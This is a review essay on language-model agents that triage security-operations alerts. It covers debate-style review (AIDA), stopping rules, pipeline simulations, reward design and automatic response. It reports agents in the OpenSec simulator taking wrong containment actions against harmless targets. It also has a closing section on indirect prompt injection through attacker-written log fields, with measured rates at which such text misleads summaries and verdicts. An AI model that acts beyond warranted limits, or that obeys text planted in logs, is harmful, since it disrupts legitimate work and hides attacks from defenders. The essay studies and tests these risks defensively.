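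For a similar reason, retrying looks more useful in ExCyTIn-Bench than it would be in a SOC. With up to three attempts, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.354 to 0.563, but the software used the true score to decide whether the agent should try again. Asking the agent to reflect on its failed attempt added nothing beyond the retry. A SOC has no true score when an agent proposes to close an alert, so it cannot retry only the wrong decisions.

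## Separate challenge, a judge and further rounds

A SOC has no answer key for checking an agent's proposal to close an alert, but it can have another agent challenge the proposal. Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) around this idea after finding that models did badly when they reviewed their own decisions in the same context. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five earlier methods. Most of that improvement came from the agent that investigates, and the challenge seems to have contributed little.

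### One round of AIDA

AIDA has four roles. The Strategist, Adversary and Judge are language-model calls with separate prompts, and the Executor is ordinary code. They pass information through the append-only ledger. A round works like this:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests a search.
2. The Executor checks the request, runs it on the SIEM and retries temporary failures. It then adds an entry to the ledger, marked as records found, an empty result or a failed search.
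3. The Strategist requests more searches until it is ready to propose a decision. After five searches it has to propose one from the evidence it has. The proposal cites ledger entries and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. The Adversary receives the alert, the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for claims that the ledger does not support, evidence that contradicts the proposal, and specific evidence that is missing. It cannot run searches.
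5. The Judge escalates the alert, dismisses it, or names the missing evidence and starts another round.

The Strategist gets five more searches in each new round, and the ledger carries over. The Judge must decide by the end of the third round. AIDA has no "uncertain" label, so an alert still unresolved by then can end as a low-confidence dismissal.

The Judge must meet a stricter standard to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. Escalating requires concrete evidence of malicious activity, while dismissing requires either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. The Judge's prompt warns that finding no related events is not enough by itself, but it also allows dismissal when the alert's own content shows no sign of attacker tools, scanning or unusual behaviour. An alert caused by an intruder using a stolen password could easily meet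 that condition. No code enforces the stricter standard, so it depends on the model following the prompt.

### The mail login

The paper's worked example starts with a successful login to a mail server by the user rebecca.blake, from an address inside the company. The Strategist found seven successful logins from that address in three minutes. It judged this too fast for a person and proposed escalating, with a confidence of 0.95.

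The Adversary objected with a strength of 0.85. The ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge agreed and dismissed the alert in the first round.

The decision was correct, but the evidence for it was weak. Someone using a stolen password from a computer inside the company could also log in seven times without a failure. The ledger did not identify the mail program or show that the user was at work. All 433 mail-login alerts in the sample are benign, so this reasoning could not lower the test score.

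### Results on the same alerts

AIDA used GPT-4.1 and the same search tools as the five earlier methods. The table also includes the simple program from the previous section that escalates every alert from two web-server rules and dismisses the rest.

| | AIDA | Direct-Prompt | Two-rule program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed (of 225) | 7 | 91 | 5 |
| False alarms (of 1,022) | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.958 | 0.744 | 0.989 |
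| Share of alerts escalated | 18.4% | 10.8% | 17.6% |
| Tokens per alert | 33,942 | 5,075 | 0 |

An investigation took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about 11 cents. Analysts received 18.4% of alerts, which was close to the minimum for a system that catches nearly every attack, because 18.0% of the sample were attacks.

If AIDA had the same recall and false-alarm rate at the invented SOC, its total cost would be about $66,000, a third of the cost of having people read every alert. But almost all the attack alerts it caught came from two web scans. It caught 217 of the 220 alerts from those scans but only one of the other five attack alerts, missing all three from a scan for network services and one of the two from the attacker gaining administrator rights. Three of its seven misses were the attack alerts with near-identical benign log lines, so they may have been impossible to get right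 from the alert alone.

Tsegai and colleagues then ran AIDA, with the same prompts, on 337 alerts from another variation of the simulation. Twenty of the alerts (about 6%) were attacks, including password cracking and data theft as well as scanning. AIDA missed one attack and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927. With so few attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as about 25%.

The missed alert came from a scan for hidden web pages. The Strategist searched for the exact page and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge had no other evidence, and they agreed to close the alert.

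### What the challenge changed

The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 of the 1,247 alerts in the main test. In all 31 cases it correctly dismissed a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed escalating, a much better record than that of the same-context reviews. Without these reversals, AIDA would have raised 43 false alarms instead of 12, and its F1 would have been about 0.90.

But the Strategist proposed dismissing seven real attacks and the Judge upheld all seven dismissals, so the miss rate stayed at 3.1% after the challenge. In this test, the separate review saved analysts some work but did not make dismissals safer.

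The Adversary did not give any warning about the seven either. Its challenge strength was 0.2 or less on every alert where the Judge upheld the Strategist, and 0.8 or more on all 31 reversals. Given this clean split, the Judge may have been mostly following the Adversary. The Judge's prompt encourages this to some extent by describing a strength below 0.4 as a sign that the Adversary essentially agrees with the proposal.

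### Which part helps

Tsegai and colleagues removed each role in turn and ran each version on 300 of the alerts to find out what each role adds. The counts below come from the paper's precision and recall.

| Version | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
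| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Removing the Judge, which leaves the final decision to the Adversary, lowers F1 by 0.057 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.131). This is the only statistically clear effect. The Adversary itself contributes only 0.006 (interval −0.020 to 0.061), so it may add nothing. The full system scores 0.035 higher than the Strategist alone, but this difference could also be due to chance.

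F1 gives little weight to missed attacks, which matter most here. Adding the Adversary to the Strategist and Judge removed three false alarms but missed two more attacks and more than doubled token use. At the invented SOC's prices, two missed attacks cost as much as 20,000 reviews. A difference of two attacks could easily be chance, but I see no reason in these results to add the Adversary.

The Strategist's own score needs more explanation. On its own, the Strategist works much like ReAct, with the same limit of five searches, but ReAct had an F1 of only 0.625 on the full sample. The alerts are not identical, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

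The Strategist's prompt probably accounts for much of AIDA's gain. It describes dismissing an alert as the higher-stakes decision and tells the model to try other search terms when a search finds little. It adds that the alert's content may be the only sign of a scan, and that traces of an attacker's tools are enough to escalate. This is good advice in general, but it fits the 220 web-scan alerts especially well. The researchers had adjusted their prompts using 170 other alerts from the same four simulated days. None of these were in the test, but many were probably very similar to the alerts that were. Running ReAct with the Strategist's prompt would show how much of the gain comes from these instructions.

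Only 10 of AIDA's 225 attack investigations included an empty search result, compared with at least 97 for each earlier method. This may be because AIDA escalated many scans based on the alert's content before it had searched much. Empty results remained a warning sign, since AIDA dismissed four of those ten attacks but only three of the other 215.

### The same protocol with other models

AIDA's results depend heavily on the model that runs it. These are the scores on the same 300 alerts, again with counts calculated from the paper's figures.

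| Model | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 | 0.952 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 | 0.777 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 | 0.098 |

Model size and F1 are both poor guides. A model with 9 billion parameters did far better than one with 120 billion. Gemma ranks well below Qwen on F1, but it missed no attacks, and its 30 extra false alarms would cost the invented SOC only $600. I would choose Gemma for that SOC, though it was tested on only 54 attacks, so its true miss rate could still be about 5%.

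### Whether further rounds help

GPT-4.1 finished all 1,247 of its investigations in the first round. AIDA's main results therefore come from a single round and provide no evidence that returning for more data helps.

It is surprising that the Judge never asked for more searches, because the Strategist often ran out. The Strategist averaged 4.79 searches before a dismissal and 2.27 before an escalation. The limit was five, so it must have used all of them in at least 79% of dismissals. The prompts may explain the Judge's behaviour. The Adversary is instructed to express incomplete evidence as a weaker challenge, and the Judge is instructed to read a weak challenge as near-agreement. The Judge could therefore mistake a gap in the evidence for agreement.

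The evidence on later rounds is mixed and comes from weaker models. With GPT-OSS 120B, further rounds corrected seven wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones, although the model still missed 21 attacks. With Llama 3.1 8B, further rounds corrected 18 wrong proposals but reversed 33 correct ones. The other three open models finished more than 99% of cases in one round.

Research on other tasks suggests that more rounds of debate between models do not reliably improve accuracy. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy tends to level off or fluctuate as the rounds go on, because the models abandon some correct answers while fixing wrong ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), debates that ended after one round reached the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer debates. The extra rounds may not have caused the errors, since harder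 questions probably take longer to settle.

Repeated review did help with programming. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a separate critic check the work of seven coding models, and average accuracy rose from 62.7% after one round of review to 65.6% after two and 66.1% after four. The critic could run the program and report a specific failure, so a review could produce new evidence. AIDA's Adversary can only reread the evidence the Strategist chose to collect. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent advantage in hiding the coding agent's working record from the critic, which casts some doubt on how much AIDA gains by withholding the Strategist's reasoning.

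AIDA also relies on the Judge to recognise when the evidence is insufficient, and models are often bad at this. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested models on case files from transport accidents, vehicle defects and similar investigations. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of cases, but closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. When the researchers removed the evidence behind a conclusion, the share of cases it closed fell by only 7 percentage points more than when they removed the same number of other items. Training a small model on worked investigations raised that difference from 6 points to 26, so the skill seems teachable.

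### Stopping rules outside the model

A team can put the stopping rule in code instead of teaching the model when to stop. Liu and Wang (2026) did this in *HESP* for small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Their controller keeps a list of possible causes for an alert, such as password guessing or an approved scan, with a probability for each. After every search, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using a table of how often each cause led to each result in earlier cases, and runs the search that should most reduce uncertainty about the cause for the resources it uses. It stops once one cause reaches a probability of 0.8 and at least one current result supports that cause.

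Liu and Wang tested the controller on 24 simulated cases, running each case three times. The table shows how often each model ended with the right cause and direct evidence for it.

| Who chooses searches | Who can stop | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 0% | 8% | 90% | 86% | 89% |
| Model | Model or code | 86% | 69% | 82% | 83% | 89% |
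| Code | Model | 0% | 93% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Code | Model or code | 92% | 92% | 92% | 88% | 92% |

Llama 3.1 8B never stopped by itself. In an earlier test, it chose another search in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when the prompt showed that no searches were left. More rounds would not help such a model, but a stopping rule fixed most of the problem. Qwen2.5 7B also chose its searches badly and did best when the code chose them.

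The larger models mostly did better when they chose when to stop searching than when a rule in the code stopped them. When the rule did worse, it had usually identified the right cause by ruling out the others, but the scoring required direct evidence. Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B kept searching until they found that evidence.

A simple record of the possible causes also helped. When Qwen2.5 32B and 72B chose their own searches from the raw results, they misclassified 25% and 37% of the cases that needed action as benign. Showing them the controller's list of probabilities for these causes cut the rates to 4% and 2%.

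These results come from a simplified setting with eight known causes, where searches nearly always return the same result for the same cause. The controller also completed 92% of cases without a language model, which suggests that the cases did not require much interpretation. A threshold of 0.8 would be far too low for closing alerts, because it allows up to a one-in-five chance of being wrong, 2,000 times the limit at the invented SOC.

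### Widening a search that finds nothing

Telling the model exactly how to change a failed search can also make repeated searching useful. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed such a procedure in *SherAgent*, working with the SOC of a large internet company. SherAgent traces an alert back to how the attacker got in, but does not decide whether to dismiss or escalate the alert.

The model fills in SQL templates designed for different kinds of event. One investigation began when the Python interpreter contacted a malicious address. SherAgent traced the interpreter back to a harmless parent process, so it looked for the origin of the script instead. The command line showed that the script was a renamed text file. A search for that file led only to the Windows file manager, and dropping the file extension from the search did not help. SherAgent then searched for the folder that contained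 the file and found the archive it came from and the program that had downloaded it.

SherAgent keeps a tree of its leads, each marked as explored, current or new, and adds at most three events after each search. It stops when the evidence meets written conditions for one of five ways an attacker can get in, such as a downloaded file or password guessing. If it runs out of leads first, it records a failure.

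On 175 solvable cases, 125 of which had missing log records, SherAgent found the right entry point in 92.2%. The company's earlier tool found it in 61.1% with the same model. SherAgent took about three minutes and cost ten cents per case. With three other models it scored between 85% and 91%, so the procedure seems to matter more than the choice of model. SherAgent gave the same result in all three runs on 88.5% of cases.

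The researchers also included 25 cases that nobody could solve from the available logs. SherAgent wrongly reported success on two or three of them in each run, compared with 17 to 22 for the earlier tool. The comparison favours SherAgent because the researchers chose cases that the earlier tool had reported solving. Even so, SherAgent usually reported failure when it had a defined way to do so.

The company has since used SherAgent on 53,849 alerts. Staff checked 980 of the results and judged more than 96% successful. Expired logs, which further rounds could not have recovered, caused 62% of the errors that Li and colleagues analysed. Another 34% came from irrelevant records. In one case, widening a search to a folder returned so many temporary files that SherAgent never found the archive it was looking for.

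All of SherAgent's test cases except the 25 unsolvable ones had an entry point to find. A triage agent that widened its searches in the same way would often be looking for an attack that never happened, and the more unrelated records it retrieved, the more likely one would look suspicious. Unlike SherAgent, it should also escalate the alert when it runs out of leads, because it has failed to explain it.

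## Simulations of the whole path from detector to analyst

The tests described so far start from an existing alert. In a working SOC, detectors determine which alerts a model receives, and a wrong verdict hides an attack only if it leaves analysts no sign of it. Canale's November 2026 study simulates the whole path, from raw log events to the analysts' queue. Sending every alert to a model led to the loss of 31% to 44% of detected attacks mentioned earlier. With better alerts and a policy for closing them, the loss was 3% or less.

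### From log events to alerts

The simulated company, which Canale modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems, has 200 people, 343 devices and 23 services running on 166 machines. The company's 35 log sources produce about 415,000 events a day. The simulator includes 26 types of attack, such as an account logging in from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later, or an engineer using emergency access when there is no emergency. It also adds plenty of benign triggers, which are harmless activities that look suspicious, such as nightly backups and the response to genuine emergencies.

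Detectors turn some of these events into signals. A fusion stage then combines the signals about each person, device or service into a risk score between 0 and 1. A new signal with weight *w* changes the risk *r* to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*), where *w* = *s* ÷ (1 + *f*/10).

Here *s* is the signal's score and *f* is the number of times its rule fires per day, so signals from noisy rules count for less. A signal with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.6 if its rule fires five times a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 100 times. Two signals of weight 0.6 in quick succession raise the risk from 0 to 0.84. The risk halves every six hours. Fusion raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, provided that two signals support the alert or one has a weight of at least 0.5.

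On a typical day in the model experiments, about 422,500 events produced 4,732 signals and 85 alerts for the model.

### Counting lost attacks

Because one attack can cause several alerts, Canale counts a detected attack as lost only when the model has closed every alert about it.

The share of attack alerts closed can differ greatly from the share of attacks lost. In one experiment, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed it evidence of an attack, but no attack was lost because each attack had another alert left. In another, a closing policy prevented 45% of the wrong closures but only 35% of the lost attacks.

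Counting lost attacks slightly overstates the pipeline's performance, since it assumes an analyst will recognise the attack from whatever remains. An alert counts towards an attack even if only one of the alert's events belongs to that attack. With the fusion method described above, the alerts about a detected attack contained 46% of the attack's events on average.

### One call, an agent or a closing policy

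In the first experiment, every fused alert went to a model, along with up to 25 events and context such as a person's role and usual working hours. The model answered "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave a confidence score. A benign verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert, and all other alerts went to an analyst.

Canale scored a day and a half of activity containing 73 attacks. The fusion stage had detected 39 of them. Flash-lite is Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 4.

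| Triage | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost (of 39) | Recall (of all 73) | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.53 | 32.7 |
| Flash-lite, single call | 31 of 59 | 17 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| Flash-lite with closing policy | 17 of 59 | 11 | 0.38 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4, single call | 21 of 59 | 12 | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, severe signals bypass it | 22 of 59 | 9 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
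| Gemini 4, agent with tools | 18 of 46 | 9 | 0.41 | 9.3 |

The losses occurred because the models judged real records of the attacks to be harmless. Neither model invented evidence by citing an event that was absent from its input. The prompt may have encouraged these judgements, since it states that legitimate activity often looks suspicious and lists examples such as backups and travel, but gives no examples of attacks. AIDA's prompt, by contrast, describes dismissal as the higher-stakes decision. Canale tried only one family of prompts, so some of the losses might be easy to avoid with a different prompt.

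Context about people and services helped flash-lite. Without it, the model's recall fell from 0.30 to 0.21, with the same number of false alarms.

The agent could look up more events and context itself. With flash-lite, this raised recall from 0.30 to 0.47, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. The benefit for Gemini 4 is less clear. Its agent judged only 46 of the 59 attack alerts and closed 39% of those, compared with 36% for the single call. It may have lost fewer attacks only because it never judged the other 13 alerts.

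The closing policy, a short piece of code, lets the model close an alert only if the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk is below 0.9. It recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had lost, but added 4.6 false alarms a day. The other 11 were still lost, so a policy alone could not make up for a poor triage model working on weak alerts.

### The full pipeline

Canale's recommended pipeline also changes what happens before the model:

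1. A severe signal from a rule that rarely fires goes straight to analysts.
2. Other signals go to a fusion stage whose rules have exceptions for known harmless activity. This stage also links people, devices and services that appear in the same events, and passes 40% of a signal's weight to its neighbours.
3. An alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes to analysts without a model call.
4. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts. The code closes an alert only if the verdict is benign with a confidence of at least 0.9.

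These limits are in code and apply whatever the model returns, whereas Tsegai and colleagues wrote AIDA's stricter standard for dismissal into a prompt.

The pipeline first ran on three simulated worlds, each covering two days. Canale then fixed the design and generated three more.

| | First three worlds | Three fresh worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Detected before the model | 127 | 128 |
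| Dependent on the model's verdict | 25 | 23 |
| Lost because of the model | 0 | 4 |
| Recall of the whole pipeline | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| False alarms a day, before → after the model | 17.8 → 5.8 | 20.0 → 5.8 |

The fresh worlds are the fairer test, because the earlier ones were also used in the experiments that shaped the design. Across all six worlds, the model lost 4 of the 48 attacks whose outcome depended on it, or 8%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

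Far more attacks were missed because they never raised an alert for the model to review, including 88 of the 216 in the fresh worlds. The problem was worst for ten attack types that Canale had held out when tuning the rules. In the first three worlds, the pipeline detected only 14 of 81 such attacks (a recall of 0.17), compared with 113 of 128 for the familiar types, and using Gemini 4 changed neither figure.

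Some of these gaps are easy to close once somebody knows about them. New detectors for unusually large database reads and data transfers raised the detection stage's recall from 0.61 to 0.69 without adding false alarms. But Canale wrote these detectors after seeing which attacks the pipeline had missed, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the pipeline would handle unfamiliar attacks.

### Policy or better input

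Most of the attacks that the policy protected would have reached analysts without it. With the policy in place, 102 of the 127 detected attacks in the first three worlds reached analysts whatever the model answered. When Canale removed the policy and the direct route for severe signals, Gemini 4 still lost only 4 of the 127, or 3%. In the first experiment, which also had no policy but used a simpler fusion stage, it had lost 12 of 39, or 31%.

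Most of the improvement therefore came from the better input. The improved fusion stage also detected more attacks, 49 compared with 39 for the simpler stage in the world used in the first experiment.

The model did not become much better at recognising attacks. In the full pipeline, it still closed 109 of the 395 attack alerts it judged (28%), compared with 36% in the first experiment. The main difference was that linking people, devices and services gave most attacks several alerts, so at least one usually stayed open. However, analysts received about 124 alerts a day, many of them about the same attacks, so a SOC would need to group them into incidents.

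Restoring the policy caught the last four attacks and added 2.5 false alarms a day. Checking the risk before calling the model, instead of afterwards, changed no decisions but avoided 19% of the calls. Unlike the input, the policy also ensures that a new model cannot close an alert whose risk is 0.9 or more, however badly the model behaves.

The cut-offs of 0.9 do not guarantee any particular error rate. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes a method that does, called conformal prediction. It uses past alerts with known answers to set a cut-off that keeps the probability of a wrong automatic answer below a chosen limit.

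The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It covers labelling an attack alert with the wrong technique, not closing a real attack. It also averages over all attack alerts, including those left to people, so with a limit of 5%, a system that answered only 10% of the alerts automatically could be wrong on half of the alerts it answered. Finally, it assumes that new alerts resemble the old ones, which would not be true of unfamiliar attack types.

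### What training rewarded

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3 4B, to do the triage on an organisation's own computers. The model first learned from labelled examples (supervised training). It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward for each verdict was as follows.

| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is harmless |
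|---|---|---|
| Benign (close) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

Suppose the probability of an attack is *p*. On average, closing the alert earns −*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 2*p*, and sending it for review earns 0.5*p*. Closing earns more when 1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*, which means *p* < 0.4. At *p* = 0.3, for example, closing earns 0.4 and review earns 0.15.

By the same arithmetic, a malicious verdict earns 1.5*p* − 0.5, which beats review once *p* exceeds 0.5. The reward therefore makes "needs review" the best answer only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.5. The invented SOC in the section on cost, by contrast, would want a person to look at any alert with a probability above one in 10,000.

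To see how training affects performance on unfamiliar attacks, Canale left ten attack types out of the training data and then tested the models on both the included and the omitted types.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed (of 170) | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed (of 83) | False alarms closed (of 159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
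| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

Every reinforcement-learning run made the model close more alerts, for both attacks and false alarms. A second round of supervised training made it close fewer attack alerts without sending more false alarms to analysts. However, the figures for unfamiliar attacks mostly concern one type, because 56 of the 83 alerts came from the use of emergency access when there was no emergency.

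The reward is a plausible cause, but the evidence is mixed. When Canale raised the penalty for closing an attack alert from 1 to 5, closing an alert should have been the best choice only if the probability of an attack was below about 0.15. The share of unfamiliar attack alerts that were closed fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of runs and rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

The training method, GRPO, is part of the explanation. It generates a group of answers to the same alert, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight answers to an attack alert are "needs review" and one is "benign", the benign answer gets a normalised score of −2.47 whether its penalty is 1 or 5, because the larger penalty increases its distance from the average and the standard deviation in the same proportion. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy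 Optimization* (2026) notes that this holds whenever a group contains only two different rewards. The larger penalty could matter only in groups with three or more.

Dividing by the standard deviation also pushes models towards overconfident predictions, as *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows mathematically. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a test on forecasting questions, models trained without this division gave better probabilities with no significant change in accuracy. A triage team that uses GRPO should probably try leaving the division out.

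These results alone are not enough to reject reinforcement learning. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 training groups in each run contained answers with different rewards, so the model had little to learn from. In a separate run that trained on every attack type, reinforcement learning reduced the share of attack alerts closed from 27% to 16%. The safest model Canale tested is still the one with two supervised passes. In the full pipeline, it missed none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it, though it left 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4.

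### A confidence that never changed

The trained models always output a confidence of 0.9 because all their supervised examples had contained that number. The policy accepted benign verdicts at 0.9 or above, so its confidence check passed them all. Raising the cut-off to 0.91 would have blocked them all, so no cut-off could have separated the doubtful verdicts from the safe ones.

Only the part of the pipeline that did not use their confidence still protected these models. The model with one supervised pass, trained this time on all the attack types, still lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on that part.

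The Gemini models did vary their confidence, and the check overrode 26 of flash-lite's closures in one world. But flash-lite's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. Gemini 4 scored somewhat better, at 0.18.

### The same alert twice

Canale set the models' temperature to 0, at which a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same alert should always get the same verdict. Flash-lite gave identical verdicts when it judged 169 alerts a second time. Gemini 4, which reasons before it answers, sometimes changed its verdicts. On a later run, it closed an alert that the pipeline had originally kept and that was the only alert for one attack.

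Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models offered over the internet can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. In a passage that Willison quotes, the lab attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which alter how many requests the server processes together.

A model that missed no attacks in one test may therefore miss some in the next, even on the same alerts. One precaution would be to run the verdict step several times before closing an alert, and escalate the alert if the verdicts differ. This would catch unstable verdicts, but not an error that the model makes every time.

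### Acting without a person

Some systems close alerts and also respond to attacks automatically, as playbooks can. Canale compared automatic response with a simulated team that reviews every alert.

| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained (of 73) | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

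The automatic system was faster on the attacks it contained, but it contained only about half as many, partly because it also closed alerts it judged benign. It took 16 actions a day, and 2 of them affected people or services doing legitimate work. Raising the confidence needed to act from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced this to 1.3 of 14 actions a day, which is hardly a safer rate.

Models can also be too quick to act. jbarnes850 (2026), in *frontier security agents lack restraint*, tested eight models in OpenSec, a simulator in which an attack continues while the agent investigates. The attacker starts with a deceptive email and then tries to steal data. The agent has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate computers, block web domains or reset accounts. Each model ran for 40 episodes. The table shows five of the models, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

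| Model | Episodes in which it acted | Episodes with a wrong action | Actions preceded by trusted evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 39% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 27% |

All eight models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against harmless targets too. GPT-5.2 first acted at about the fourth step. It repeatedly blocked harmless billing and personnel websites, apparently because such sites are common targets.

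Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 took wrong actions in only 18 episodes each, in large part because they often took no action at all. Sonnet 4.5 took a wrong action in 72% of the episodes in which it acted. Kimi K2.5 did so in 86%, a slightly higher rate than GPT-5.2's. In the 15 episodes where Sonnet 4.5 took no action, the attacker always reached the stage of stealing data.

These models are no longer the newest, and the test may not have shown them at their best. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the models were run without a request for reasoning, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 used none. Every episode contained a real attack, so the results do not show how often an agent would disrupt a network that was not under attack.

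jbarnes850 also trained a small Qwen model in the simulator, and it took a wrong action in 70% of episodes. The comparison was with Sonnet 4.5 instead of the same Qwen model before training, so it is impossible to tell whether training helped.

Models closed too many attacks in Canale's simulator because the prompt stressed harmless explanations, and acted too readily in OpenSec because it placed them in the middle of an attack with the tools to stop it. A model that is cautious in one role may not be in another, so a SOC needs to test how it closes alerts and how it contains attacks separately.

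### One simulator, crowded with attacks

Canale designed the architecture and then built the simulator, the attacks and most of the detection rules used to test it. In the simulation, every system keeps records, and tables show which device belongs to whom and which service runs where, so the events of an attack are easier to link than they would be in most companies.

The detectors did much worse on real records. Canale ran them on 58 days of login data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a staged attack. With false alarms limited to 100 a day, the detectors found the attackers' activity only once. The data came from a single type of log, so there was little to link. The test covered only detection, and the full pipeline with a model has no equivalent result on real logs.

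The simulated company also has about 49 attacks a day, while the supercomputing centre recorded 11 successful attacks in four years. With so many attacks among 200 people, signals from separate attacks could combine on the same person or service and push its risk above 0.9. The policy might then protect more attacks than it would in a real company.

The high density of attacks also distorts the trade-off in the other direction, making the system look worse. In the first experiment, Gemini 4 saved analysts fewer than four false alarms for each attack it lost. If the detectors found only one attack a month and the false alarms stayed the same, the single-call system would save about 2,900 reviews for each lost attack. That is still too few for the invented SOC, where a missed attack costs as much as 10,000 reviews.

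Based on the results from the fresh worlds, the full pipeline would save about 13,600 reviews for each lost attack, enough to justify closing alerts automatically. The margin is thin, because the figure would have been about 9,100 if the model had lost six attacks in those worlds instead of four.

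## Untrusted text in logs and how pipelines limit its effect

Most of the results so far involve attackers who made no attempt to influence the model. A real attacker can easily try, because many logs include text that outsiders write. A web server usually records the requested address and the browser's description of itself, both of which the visitor's software chooses. A login log records whatever username someone tries. A model that later reads these logs may treat such text as an instruction or as a fact about the case. This is called *indirect prompt injection*, in which text inside the data a model is working on changes its output.

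### Who writes a log record

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) gives three reasons why hostile text is harder to handle in logs than in web pages or documents. An attacker who plants text in a document has to wait for someone to retrieve it, whereas a server logs requests automatically. Security logs exist to record hostile activity, so a pipeline can't treat its input as harmless. And a single request can contain both an attack and text meant to hide it, so the record needed to prove the attack may also mislead the model.

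How far a defender can trust a record depends on who could have written it.

| Content | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Requested web address, browser description, attempted username | Anyone who can reach the service |
| Command line, program path, stated reason for using special access | Someone already inside the network |
| Time of the event, whether a login succeeded | The system that keeps the log |
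| Register of approved scanners, approved changes | The organisation's own staff |

Whoever made the 286 failed login attempts in the example supplied the username "daryl", and the server recorded each failure. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account may also be able to write to the last two rows.

Information from outside the company needs the same caution. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) points out that hostile text can also arrive through threat-intelligence feeds, which a SIEM may consult to check whether an address is known to be malicious.

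According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a model treats planted text as an instruction where a human examiner would treat it as a claim, and human review fails when the model reads evidence that the examiner doesn't. This happens when an agent closes an alert automatically.

### Misled summaries and misled verdicts

Pandey and Bhujang tested how hostile text affects different triage steps. They asked GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, to classify invented log records, summarise them or recommend a response. They added one of four kinds of hostile text to each of the 120 attack records in each test. The table shows how often this text misled the model, averaged over the four kinds in every column but the last.

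| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending | All three tasks | Summarising, most effective text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% | 96% |
| Fields marked as data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% | 75% |
| Marking and keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% | 35% |
| Marking and fixed output | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% | 38% |

Summarising was the most vulnerable task under every defence. This matters for the workflow of Eilertsen and colleagues, where the verdict step receives only the summary. If hostile text causes the summary to omit an attack, the verdict step cannot detect the omission.

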